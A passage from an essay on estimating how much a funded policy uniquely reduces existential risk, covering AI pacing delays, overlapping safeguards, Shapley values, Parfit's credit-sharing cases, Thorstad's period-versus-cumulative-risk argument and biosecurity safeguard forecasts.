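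Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that members of the AI Futures Project modelled the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities and got a median of only two to three days, which they think is slightly too low. The two judgements are compatible, because six weeks can remove much of a company's lead while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI.

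One milestone in the group's AI Futures Model, which Jaffe and Sherburn also used, is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model sets a requirement for this milestone in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They have based the requirement on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and more recently on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The model projects how quickly companies will reach it, allowing for AI's help with research. To estimate the effect of a slowdown, the forecasters change the inputs it would affect and compare the new dates with the old ones.

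Lifland points out that Anthropic's research continued during the delay. Its researchers could still use existing models to improve algorithms and run experiments, so the postponed run should start with better methods than it would have had in November. That probably explains most of the difference between six weeks and two or three days. Measured only in time, continued progress makes up for about 94% of the delay.

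Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future models, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. The AI Futures Project expects the waiting periods to have larger effects.

| Measure | Median modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
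| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delays are modest because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. They and Lifland rely on the same model of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

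### What rivals do with the time

The effect of Anthropic's delay on risk also depends on how its rivals respond. Amodei hopes for crowding in, which he calls a "Race to the Top". By his account, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in those practices. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

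His account makes crowding in plausible for practices that help with recruitment, but slowing down directly puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If rivals continue, they may build the dangerous model first. If they are also less careful, the delay could raise the risk, in which case D would exceed 100%.

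Soon after the announcement, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discussed a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits that developers would commit not to cross. This is what crowding in would look like, but nothing shows that Anthropic's delay caused it. OpenAI also had reasons of its own, since a security breach had already forced it to pause training earlier in the year, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If companies pause after frightening incidents anyway, those later pauses would have achieved some of what a voluntary delay achieves.

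An American AI slowdown might slow foreign rivals too, though people usually fear the opposite. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is roughly four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies rely partly on American algorithms and on training their models with the outputs of American ones. The group also thinks China might choose to slow down. If it didn't, American companies would have at most about a year before they had to speed up again.

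### Why days of delay are not yet a risk reduction

The risk from building superintelligence comes mostly from the transition to it, so a three-day delay reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time to make the transition safer. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the same point about slowing down in general. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

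To convert days of delay into percentage points, a funder needs to know how much each day reduces risk. Suppose that two extra years of alignment work would halve Ord's 10% risk from AI, and that each day contributes equally. A delay of two and a half days would then avert about 0.017 pp. That is a lot for one company's decision, but the estimate depends entirely on the assumption about what two years would achieve. Lifland doubts that alignment is only a year or two from a solution, and thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If nobody uses the extra days for alignment work, the reduction is zero.

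The modelled delay also leaves out Amodei's stated aims of better alignment and security, which could lower risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. To estimate the unique part, we would need to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved to later stages of training anyway, in which case the announcement changed little.

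If the delay was real, its unique effect on security depends on when the improvements would have been ready without it. If Anthropic would have finished them by January anyway, the delay would uniquely avert only the risk that somebody stole the new weights before then, when the model would have been only partly trained and worth less to a thief. If Anthropic could make the improvements only by taking staff off the training run, the delay might uniquely avert much more.

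## Overlapping safeguards and the division of credit

If several funders each pay for a safeguard against the same risk, their unique reductions will not add up to what they achieve together. For example, a hazard might have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and two safeguards might each block 90% of that risk. If the safeguards fail independently, the second also blocks 90% of the risk that remains after the first.

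| Safeguards in place | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Either one | 1% |
| Both | 0.1% |

Either safeguard alone removes 9 pp, which is its overall reduction (G). Given the other, it removes only 0.9 pp, which is its unique reduction (U), so displacement is 90%. Together they remove 9.9 pp. The two overall reductions add up to 18 pp, which is more than the whole risk. The two unique reductions add up to 1.8 pp, less than a fifth of the 9.9 pp that the safeguards remove together.

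If both safeguards were perfect, each would have a unique reduction of zero, because the other would stop everything on its own. Yet removing both would bring back the full 10% risk. Each funder could be right that withdrawing alone would change nothing, but the result could be disastrous if both withdrew.

The unique reductions of several policies can also add up to more than the policies achieve together. Suppose that a detection network and a drug stockpile together remove 4 percentage points of risk, but the drug works only if doctors give it early, and early warning is useless without the drug. Removing either one would lose the whole reduction, so each has a unique reduction of 4 points, and the sum is 8. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins the votes of two judges on a panel of three. Either of those judges could have reversed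 the result, and so could the debater.

### What people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used a mining accident to test ways of dividing credit for a joint achievement. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift that can save them. Five people are available, but one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other lives. If all five stand on the platform and split the credit equally, each counts as saving 20 people. The fifth person would therefore choose the platform, and the ten others would die even though four people could have saved the miners.

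In a second version, only four people are available, and one of them could save 50 lives elsewhere. That person's equal share of the hundred miners is 25, so leaving looks better, but then the miners die. Parfit calls this way of counting the share-of-the-total view. He rejects it and argues that people should choose the act that results in the most benefit to others. This rule gives the right answer in both versions, and for a funder choosing a single grant it means using U.

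Parfit then considered two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. As with the perfect safeguards, neither shot makes any difference given the other. He argued that each person still acts wrongly, because the two acts together harm the victim. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. But there isn't always a single smallest group. When five people stand on the platform and four would be enough, any two could make the rescue fail by leaving, so there are ten smallest groups.

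Four years later, Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) withdrew the appeal to joint effects. He now held that the two shooters together act wrongly, but that whether either shooter deserves blame depends on what that shooter intended and had reason to believe. He also held that people should decide what to do by looking at the expected effects of their own acts, taking into account any small chance that others will behave differently.

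That reasoning also gives a better answer than zero for the perfect safeguards. If there is a 5% chance that one of them will lapse, the other has an expected unique reduction of 0.5 pp (5% of 10 pp). A funder can account for that chance without deciding whether groups can act wrongly, which philosophers still dispute. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson denies that consequentialists need to consider joint effects at all. Eggleston thinks they do, but argues that Parfit's version of this requirement makes merely taking part in a group matter morally, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view.

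### Averaging over every order of arrival

The Shapley value divides a joint result by crediting each participant with the amount it adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. These credits add up to the whole result. Two safeguards have two possible orders, and each removes 9 pp of risk if it comes first and 0.9 pp if it comes second. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 4.95 pp, and the two values add up to 9.9 pp. If both were perfect, each would get 5 pp.

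Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. Participants' Shapley values always add up to their total impact, equal participants get equal values, and nobody can claim more by waiting to go last. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so each had almost no counterfactual impact, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

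Sempere also claims that using the Shapley value leads to better decisions. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. The joint project needs both of them, so each is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units. Sempere concludes that both would choose it if they maximised counterfactual impact, although the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Each person's Shapley value from the joint project is 7.5, so two people who maximised Shapley value would choose the separate projects.

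But counterfactual reasoning doesn't force Alice and Bob into the worse outcome. If Alice expects Bob to fund a separate project, her money would achieve nothing in the joint one, so she should fund a separate project too. Their choices depend on what each expects the other to do. Parfit discusses a choice with the same structure in his draft, and answers that each person should expect the other to aim for the obviously best outcome. In practice, Alice and Bob could also talk to each other.

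The Shapley value does worse when one person has already decided. Suppose Bob has paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund something else and produce 10. Her Shapley value is still 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the alternative, so maximising it would leave the world 5 units worse off. This repeats the share-of-the-total mistake. In Parfit's two mining cases, the Shapley values are 20 and 25 lives, the same as the equal shares, and maximising them leads to the same needless deaths.

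*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations involving cooperation, but Alice's choice is a counterexample if she bases it on the Shapley value. She could avoid the mistake by treating Bob's payment as fixed, which leaves her as the only participant. As Sempere points out, the Shapley value for a single participant is the counterfactual impact.

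The Shapley value also depends on who counts as one participant. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the vaccination rate in an Indian state of 10 million people from 30% to 35%. Its counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations, at 20 cents each. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's Shapley value for the same work is about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each.

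### Which number answers which question

Suppose that each of the two 90% safeguards costs $100 million, and that the same money spent elsewhere would remove 2 pp of some other risk. A funder who is sure that the other safeguard will go ahead should use U. The second safeguard would remove only 0.9 pp, so the money does more good elsewhere. But if two funders each assume that the other will go ahead, neither safeguard gets built. Two funders who used Shapley values would each credit their own safeguard with 4.95 pp and build it.

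| How the two funders spend $200 million | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 9.9 pp |
| One safeguard and one other project | 11 pp |
| Two other projects | 4 pp |

The best plan is to build exactly one safeguard, but neither method reliably leads to it. Funders who can plan together should compare the total risk removed by each combination of safeguards. If they can't, each should estimate how likely the other is to go ahead. A safeguard that removes 9 pp of risk on its own, but only 0.9 pp as the second, removes more than 2 pp in expectation if the other is less than about 86% likely to exist.

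Shapley values become more misleading as safeguards accumulate. A third safeguard of the same quality would remove only another 0.09 pp, but its Shapley value would be 3.33 pp, the average of the 9, 0.9 and 0.09 pp removed by the first, second and third safeguards. A funder who compared 3.33 pp with the 2 pp available elsewhere would fund the third safeguard even though it would have almost no effect.

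After the work is done, people may want to divide a prize, or to add up the results of many grants without counting anything twice. The Shapley value suits both purposes, because the shares sum to the total and nobody is using them to choose between projects. *Shapley values an introductory example* suggests using it to divide the winnings of a team of card players. The division is still partly a convention, since it changes if a government is counted as ten agencies instead of one. It is also a poor guide to who deserves funding next, which depends more on how good people's decisions were given what they knew.

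### What independence assumes

Multiplying 10% by 0.1 and again by 0.1 assumes that when the first safeguard fails, the second is no more likely to fail than usual. In *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Cotton-Barratt similarly multiplies the chance of a small disaster by the chance that it becomes a large one, and then by the chance that a large one causes extinction. Halving any of the three halves the product. He suggests looking for cheap opportunities at whichever stage people have neglected, such as slowing an engineered pandemic if most work so far has gone into keeping terrorists away from dangerous agents.

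His formula is exact, because each chance is conditional on the earlier stage. But halving one of them halves the total only if the others stay the same. Suppose that half of all outbreaks are mild ones that would never spread far. A policy that prevents only the mild outbreaks would halve the chance of a small disaster but double the chance that a small disaster becomes a large one, so it would remove no extinction risk.

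Two safeguards can fail together for similar reasons. In every row of the next table, each safeguard alone still blocks 90% of the 10% risk.

| Chance that the second fails when the first has failed | Removed by the second | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (each covers the other's gaps) | 1.0 pp | 0% |
| 10% (independent) | 0.9 pp | 0.1% |
| 50% (some shared causes) | 0.5 pp | 0.5% |
| 100% (they always fail together) | 0 pp | 1.0% |

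The last row could describe two safeguards that rely on the same inspectors and work perfectly unless a government disbands the inspectors, which has a 10% chance of happening. If the safeguards failed independently, the second would remove 0.9 pp of risk. The best possible arrangement raises that by only 0.1 pp, whereas a shared cause of failure can reduce it to zero. A funder who assumes independence is therefore much more likely to overestimate a second safeguard badly than to underestimate it badly.

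A new safeguard is more valuable when the existing ones share a weakness that it lacks. If two safeguards are in place and half of the first's failures also defeat the second, a risk of 0.5% remains. A third safeguard that fails independently and blocks 90% of that risk would remove 0.45 percentage points, five times as much as it would if the first two failed independently of each other.

### Two safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

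In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts for two real safeguards. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. According to TIME, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025.

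The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. One was for AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The other was for major economies to require companies that synthesize DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

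Together, the safeguards remove 0.85 pp a year, or 89% of the 0.95 pp that AI adds. The study's headline results include only this combined effect, which is compatible with almost any unique share. The next table assumes that the two safeguards are equally effective and, in the independent case, that they act only on the risk AI adds.

| How the safeguards overlap | Each alone (G) | Each given the other (U) | Unique share |
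|---|---|---|---|
| They stop different attacks | 0.43 pp | 0.43 pp | 100% |
| They fail independently | 0.64 pp | 0.21 pp | 32% |
| Either one stops everything that both would stop | 0.85 pp | 0 pp | 0% |

A forecast for one safeguard alone is enough to calculate what the other adds. For example, if screening alone would lower the risk to 0.7%, screening's G is 0.55 pp and the unique reduction from model safeguards is 0.30 pp. The difference between two medians is only a rough estimate, though, because each median forecast may come from a different expert.

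The safeguards are probably not fully independent. An AI model without safeguards might help its user evade screening when ordering materials, and an attacker skilled enough to defeat one safeguard is more likely than average to defeat the other. If the combined reduction is 0.85 percentage points, these shared weaknesses put the unique share between 0% and 32%. Still, somebody using such a model would face screening, which is a good reason to have both safeguards, and experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured layered defences that include both.

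The size of the combined reduction is very uncertain. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 people on the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The survey accompanied a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

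The 1.25% forecast assumes that AI enables half of non-experts to succeed. In the trial it came nowhere near doing so, though models have improved a lot since. The experts in the first study underestimated AI on a different test. Most did not expect it to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The forecasts also concern epidemics that kill 100,000 people, and an attacker capable of threatening humanity's survival might get past both safeguards more easily.

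A funder deciding whether to fund model safeguards also can't assume that screening will be in force. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades in which American screening was largely voluntary, followed by moves towards enforcement under both the Biden and Trump administrations. If mandatory screening has a 50% chance of being in place and the two safeguards are independent, the expected unique reduction from model safeguards is about 0.43 pp a year, twice what it would be if screening were certain.

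## Whether an averted catastrophe is followed by another

A policy may be the only thing that prevents a catastrophe this century, yet the people it saves may die in a different one next century. That possibility changes how much each percentage point of unique risk reduction is worth. It isn't displacement, because nothing else would have prevented the first catastrophe.

### Period risk and cumulative risk

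Period risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe within a stated period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance that one ever happens. Suppose the period risk is 10% in each of the next three centuries and almost zero after that. The chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the cumulative risk is 27.1%.

Now suppose a policy uniquely lowers the first century's risk by 0.01 pp, from 10% to 9.99%. The chance of surviving all three centuries rises to 0.9001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9081%, so the cumulative risk falls by 0.0081 pp. The policy keeps 81% of its effect because people who survive the first century have an 81% chance of surviving the next two. In general:

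Fall in cumulative risk = U × S

Here S is the chance that the people saved avoid every later existential catastrophe. It shrinks quickly if the high risk lasts longer.

| How long the risk stays at 10% a century | S | Fall in cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 centuries | 81% | 0.0081 pp |
| 10 centuries | 39% | 0.0039 pp |
| 50 centuries | 0.6% | 0.00006 pp |
| Forever | 0% | 0 pp |

The policy still does some good in the last row because humanity lasts longer on average, even though it is certain to die out eventually. If the risk stays at 10% a century forever, the policy adds about five weeks to humanity's expected future. If the risk falls to 0.001% a century after three centuries, it adds about 810 years.

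### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people have overstated the value of reducing risk because they confuse the two measures. One calculation he criticizes is Bostrom's. If humanity could live on Earth for another billion years, the future might hold 10^16 lives, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^8 lives.

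That is true only if the cumulative risk falls by a millionth of a percentage point. If the risk is the same in every century, it has to be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%. Such a small cut could therefore require keeping risk extraordinarily low for ten million centuries, and people alive today have little influence over most of them.

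This is a good objection to multiplying a fall in this century's risk by 10^16 lives. But the calculation assumes that the risk never changes, so it doesn't show that small cuts in period risk always have small effects on cumulative risk. In the three-century example, a cut of 0.01 percentage points in a single century lowers cumulative risk by thousands of times Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. A funder can use either period or cumulative risk, but needs a forecast of later risk to convert between them.

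Thorstad shows how much the forecast matters by reworking an estimate from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. They counted extinction as a loss of 10^16 life-years, or ten billion people living for a million years, which assumes that nothing else would end humanity sooner. In one of their three models, the biological risk is between 0.005% and 0.014% a century. The table gives the cost per life-year in that model if the policy lowers only this century's risk, and adds a case in which the danger passes.

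| Total existential risk | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| No other catastrophe for a million years | $18–50 |
| 20% a century for three centuries, then almost none | $28–78 |
| 1% a century throughout | $1,800–5,000 |
| 20% a century throughout | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year. The biosecurity spending costs less than that per life-year if the danger passes within three centuries, but hundreds of times more if the risk stays at 20%.

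Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that if the risk is constant from century to century, lowering it by 0.1 percentage points this century adds about 50 years to humanity's expected future when the risk is 0.2% a century, but only six months when it is 20%. People who stress how dangerous the world is may therefore be weakening the case for their own work. However, a high risk may be easier to lower by a given number of points. Halving this century's risk adds 50 expected years whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, so the two effects cancel out if the same money would halve either risk.

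### If the danger is about to pass

The usual reply to Thorstad is the time-of-perils hypothesis, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, existential risk is high now because people have invented technologies they can't yet manage, but it will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Thorstad accepts that this could make reducing risk enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. His figures below show how many centuries of human existence a policy adds in expectation if it cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

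| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger never passed, the policy would add 0.1 centuries, so a safe period that begins after 50 centuries is almost irrelevant. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

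These figures treat every century as equally valuable. If later centuries are better or more populous, survival is worth more in every case, but the gain is much larger when later risk is low. The figures also assume that the policy works for exactly a century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to any path of risk and to policy effects of any duration. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, or about 20% in total, and then 0.01% a year until the universe ends in year 10,000. A policy that halves the risk for the first five years adds about 29 years in expectation, compared with 2.5 if the risk never fell.

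### Why risk might fall

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a large fall are weak. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. Richer societies might spend more on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, this eventually drives risk towards zero, but the model assumes that risk grows with consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pathogens grow mainly with technology. A world government would have more reason than any one country to prevent extinction, but it would represent less than seven times as many people as India or China, which each contain more than 15% of the world's population.

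Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap, since many people who expect the danger to pass think AI will be the reason. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that humanity faces the risk from superintelligence at most once. Either nobody can build it, or it arrives and people either survive or don't. This makes it a transition risk, in the terms used earlier.

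Removing the risk from AI helps, but not enough on its own. Taking Ord's 10% for AI out of his one in six leaves a risk of about 7%. If that continued every century, the survivors could expect about 12 more centuries, compared with 5 if the risk stayed at one in six. To get a very long future, they would need superintelligence to permanently remove the other risks too.

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a Rethink Priorities report, breaks the AI version of the argument into 18 premises. If all were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard offers these numbers only as an illustration, but concludes that it is reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability.

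The chance that the survivors stay safe is probably much higher than that. Five of the premises explain why AI is dangerous, for example that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. If those are false, a policy on AI has less risk to remove, but survivors of other catastrophes are safer. Others concern whether future lives will be good and how to value them. Only about six bear directly on whether the survivors stay safe:

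- Other dangers don't kill everyone before aligned AI arrives.
- Aligned AI can deal with those dangers.
- It can also stop misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned.
- No malicious group gains control of it.
- No unforeseen danger defeats it.

If each has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 18%, and at 90% each it is 53%. They are likely to be true or false together, which would raise both figures. For instance, an AI that could end the risk from pandemics could probably stop a misaligned rival as well.

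Ord is more optimistic. In *The Precipice*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six this century and about one in two over humanity's whole future. This implies that if humanity survives the century, it has a 60% chance of avoiding every later catastrophe. Nobody has good evidence for a particular value of S, but the gap between 18% and 60% is small next to the disagreement over how much risk a given sum of money removes.

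Even a small chance that the risk will eventually fall can account for most of a policy's expected benefit. The policy described earlier adds five weeks if the risk stays at 10% forever and 810 years if it falls to 0.001% after three centuries. If the second case has a 1% chance, the policy adds about eight years in expectation, almost all of them from that case. Bernard warns that someone who reasons this way has to be comfortable letting small probabilities decide where the money goes.

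It also matters whether the risk stays low. Suppose it falls after three centuries but returns to 10% for one century in every hundred. Then, even if we are sure that the risk will fall, the policy adds about eight years instead of 810. Thorstad points out that a few careless generations can undo the work of many careful ones. If one generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

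### Whether the effect fades anyway

Some effective altruists doubt that preventing near-term extinction makes a long future much more likely, however low later risk may be. They expect it mostly to delay extinction slightly. They point out that the measurable benefits of other good works, such as health programmes, seem to fade within decades or centuries, and they think the effect of preventing extinction probably fades too, perhaps exponentially.

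Their critics reply that the chance of reaching a distant century is the chance of surviving the first century, times the chance of surviving the second, and so on. Raising the first of these chances raises the product in the same proportion unless a later one falls. In the three-century example, cutting the first century's risk from 10% to 9.99% would have a lasting effect unless it also raised the second century's risk to 10.01%, or did something equivalent later. It would be a strange coincidence if every policy did this. Getting better at preventing pandemics this century will, if anything, make people better at it in the next.

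The critics also cite childbirth. Birth takes up a tiny part of a life, but good medical care during it can add decades, because a baby who survives is usually past the worst danger. The doubters answer that the comparison fails at a larger scale, since they expect a risk to be harder to reduce when more depends on it. That may be true, but it is a reason to expect a small U. A funder who has already estimated U from how the policy works would count the same difficulty twice by lowering the estimate for this reason.

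The critics have the better argument. The lack of evidence for effects that last many centuries only weakly supports fading, because nobody has been able to track a modern programme's effects for that long. High later risk does shrink the effect on cumulative risk, but a funder who multiplies U by S has already allowed for that.

The doubters are right about policies that only postpone a catastrophe. Suppose the police stop a group from releasing a pathogen in 2030, but the group keeps its notes and tries again in 2035. The risk before 2035 falls, but the later risk rises by nearly as much. Delaying a dangerous AI model has the same effect if nobody uses the time to make it safer. A funder should therefore measure U over a period long enough to include the second attempt.

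### Which worlds the policy saves

So far, we have assumed that S is the same in every world the policy might save. Trammell, in *Which World Gets Saved*, points out that those worlds may not be typical. A policy makes a difference only where a catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and the reason for that catastrophe may also affect what happens after it is averted.

Suppose we don't know whether human violence will keep declining or world wars will recur forever. Work to prevent nuclear war mostly saves worlds where wars recur, which have worse prospects. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting one saves a world with average prospects. Trammell adds in the discussion below the essay that if your efforts really did prevent a nuclear war, the world is probably more prone to nuclear war than you had thought.

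The same reasoning applies even more strongly to unique risk reduction, because a policy's risk reduction is unique only where nobody else would have averted the same risk. In the next table, the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. The policy's overall effect is the same in both cases, but other people are much more likely to step in later if the world is careful.

| | Careful world | Careless world | Average |
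|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk reduction (G) | 2 pp | 2 pp | 2 pp |
| Displacement (D) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Unique risk reduction (U) | 0.2 pp | 1.8 pp | 1.0 pp |
| Chance of avoiding every later catastrophe (S) | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Fall in cumulative risk | 0.18 pp | 0.54 pp | 0.36 pp |

A funder who multiplied the average U by the average S would expect cumulative risk to fall by 0.6 pp. The correct figure is 0.36 pp, because nine-tenths of the unique reduction comes from the careless world. As with G and D, the funder has to multiply U by S in each kind of world before averaging.

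The effect can be just as large when AI is the later safeguard. In the earlier pandemic-policy example, aligned superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving in year 10, but those worlds contributed only 6 of the policy's 28 unique years. Another 20 came from worlds with no superintelligence this century, and 2 came from worlds where a misaligned superintelligence took over. Suppose the survivors' chance of avoiding every later catastrophe is 90% with an aligned superintelligence, 10% with none and 0% with a misaligned one. The simple average of S is then 56%, but the average weighted by unique years is 26%.

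Readers of Trammell's essay raised good objections to the nuclear example. Many catastrophes would be accidents, which are weaker evidence of how violent people are. Human behaviour can also change a lot over centuries, so a war that nearly happened in 2030 may be poor evidence about people in 2500. Trammell accepted that this was a good argument against relying much on the example, but maintained that the general point could still apply for other reasons, for example because a near-catastrophe is also evidence about technology.

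How much a funder should lower S therefore depends on why nobody else would have averted the catastrophe. If governments knew about the danger and ignored it, they will probably ignore the next one too. If nobody else had thought of the solution, people in the worlds it saves may be about as careful as people in any others.

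## Estimating uniqueness directly or from its two parts

Most of the examples so far have calculated the unique risk reduction, U, from the overall reduction, G, and displacement, D. A funder could instead estimate U directly by asking how much risk the policy would avert that nothing later would have averted.

U is hard to estimate directly because the events it covers are hard to picture. For the network that tests sewage for new pathogens, someone has to imagine a century of engineered outbreaks, leave out those the network would miss and those a later vaccine or another country's network would stop, and judge how likely the rest are. The answer might be around one in a thousand, and nobody has records of such events. Evidence for each step is easier to find separately. Past laboratory accidents give some idea of the hazard, trials show how early sewage tests detect a virus, and budgets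 and schedules show who else is building a defence and when it might be ready.

Estimating U directly avoids the imaginary worlds needed to estimate G. A funder can start from a forecast that already includes society's response, such as Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics, and get U without estimating D. But the catastrophes that everyone else would fail to stop may be very different from the cases in the trials.

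### Starting from something large enough to picture

Sempere faced a similar choice when he set benchmarks for grants in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. He thinks estimating a project's effect on existential risk directly will probably be too complicated, and that people who take such estimates far enough may stop trusting their own numbers. So he estimated the effect of the whole AI safety community before that of one researcher. He could form a view about the community, but for one researcher he would have to multiply the chance that their research is on the right track by the chance that it makes the difference between catastrophe and survival. The result would be too small for him to judge intuitively.

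He assumed the community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points (pp). He also assumed the community has 300 to 10,000 members, who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked in the field for three to seven years on average. These assumptions imply a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 pp, with a median of about $27 million.

Sempere remarks that multiplying several wide ranges often produces a narrower one. Here the result spans a factor of about 700, which is wider than the range of any of the four inputs. It is narrower only than the 33,000-fold range between the result with every input at its most favourable value and the result with every input at its least favourable. Splitting an estimate reduces uncertainty only if people can judge the parts better than the whole.

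It is not clear that they can here. Sempere chose 2 percentage points as his upper limit because he was sure that the true figure was below 5. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community was smaller than he assumed and had reduced risk by more. Sempere also counted only the community's benefits, although he thinks the community may have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

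Dividing by the number of researchers also gives the average researcher's effect, which may be much larger than the effect of adding one more. In Cotton-Barratt's models, each doubling of a field achieves about the same amount. On that assumption, if a field has grown from 10 people to 3,000, the average person who joined during that growth has achieved nearly six times as much as the next person will. The funder would still have to subtract whatever others would have done in that next person's place.

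### Whether displacement is uniqueness under another name

A sceptic could object that estimating D is a roundabout way of estimating uniqueness. A funder who guesses a 90% chance that somebody would have solved the problem anyway has judged the policy to be 10% unique. That guess is as unreliable as a direct estimate, for the same reasons, and multiplying it by G only makes it look more rigorous.

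The objection doesn't apply if the funder calculates D by forecasting when each later safeguard will arrive and how much of the policy's risk reduction it will duplicate. A telescope engineer can forecast a launch date without knowing that anyone is seeking funding for a rocket. The funder can also correct D if a forecast proves wrong, as the asteroid telescopes' schedules did, which isn't possible with a bare guess of 90%.

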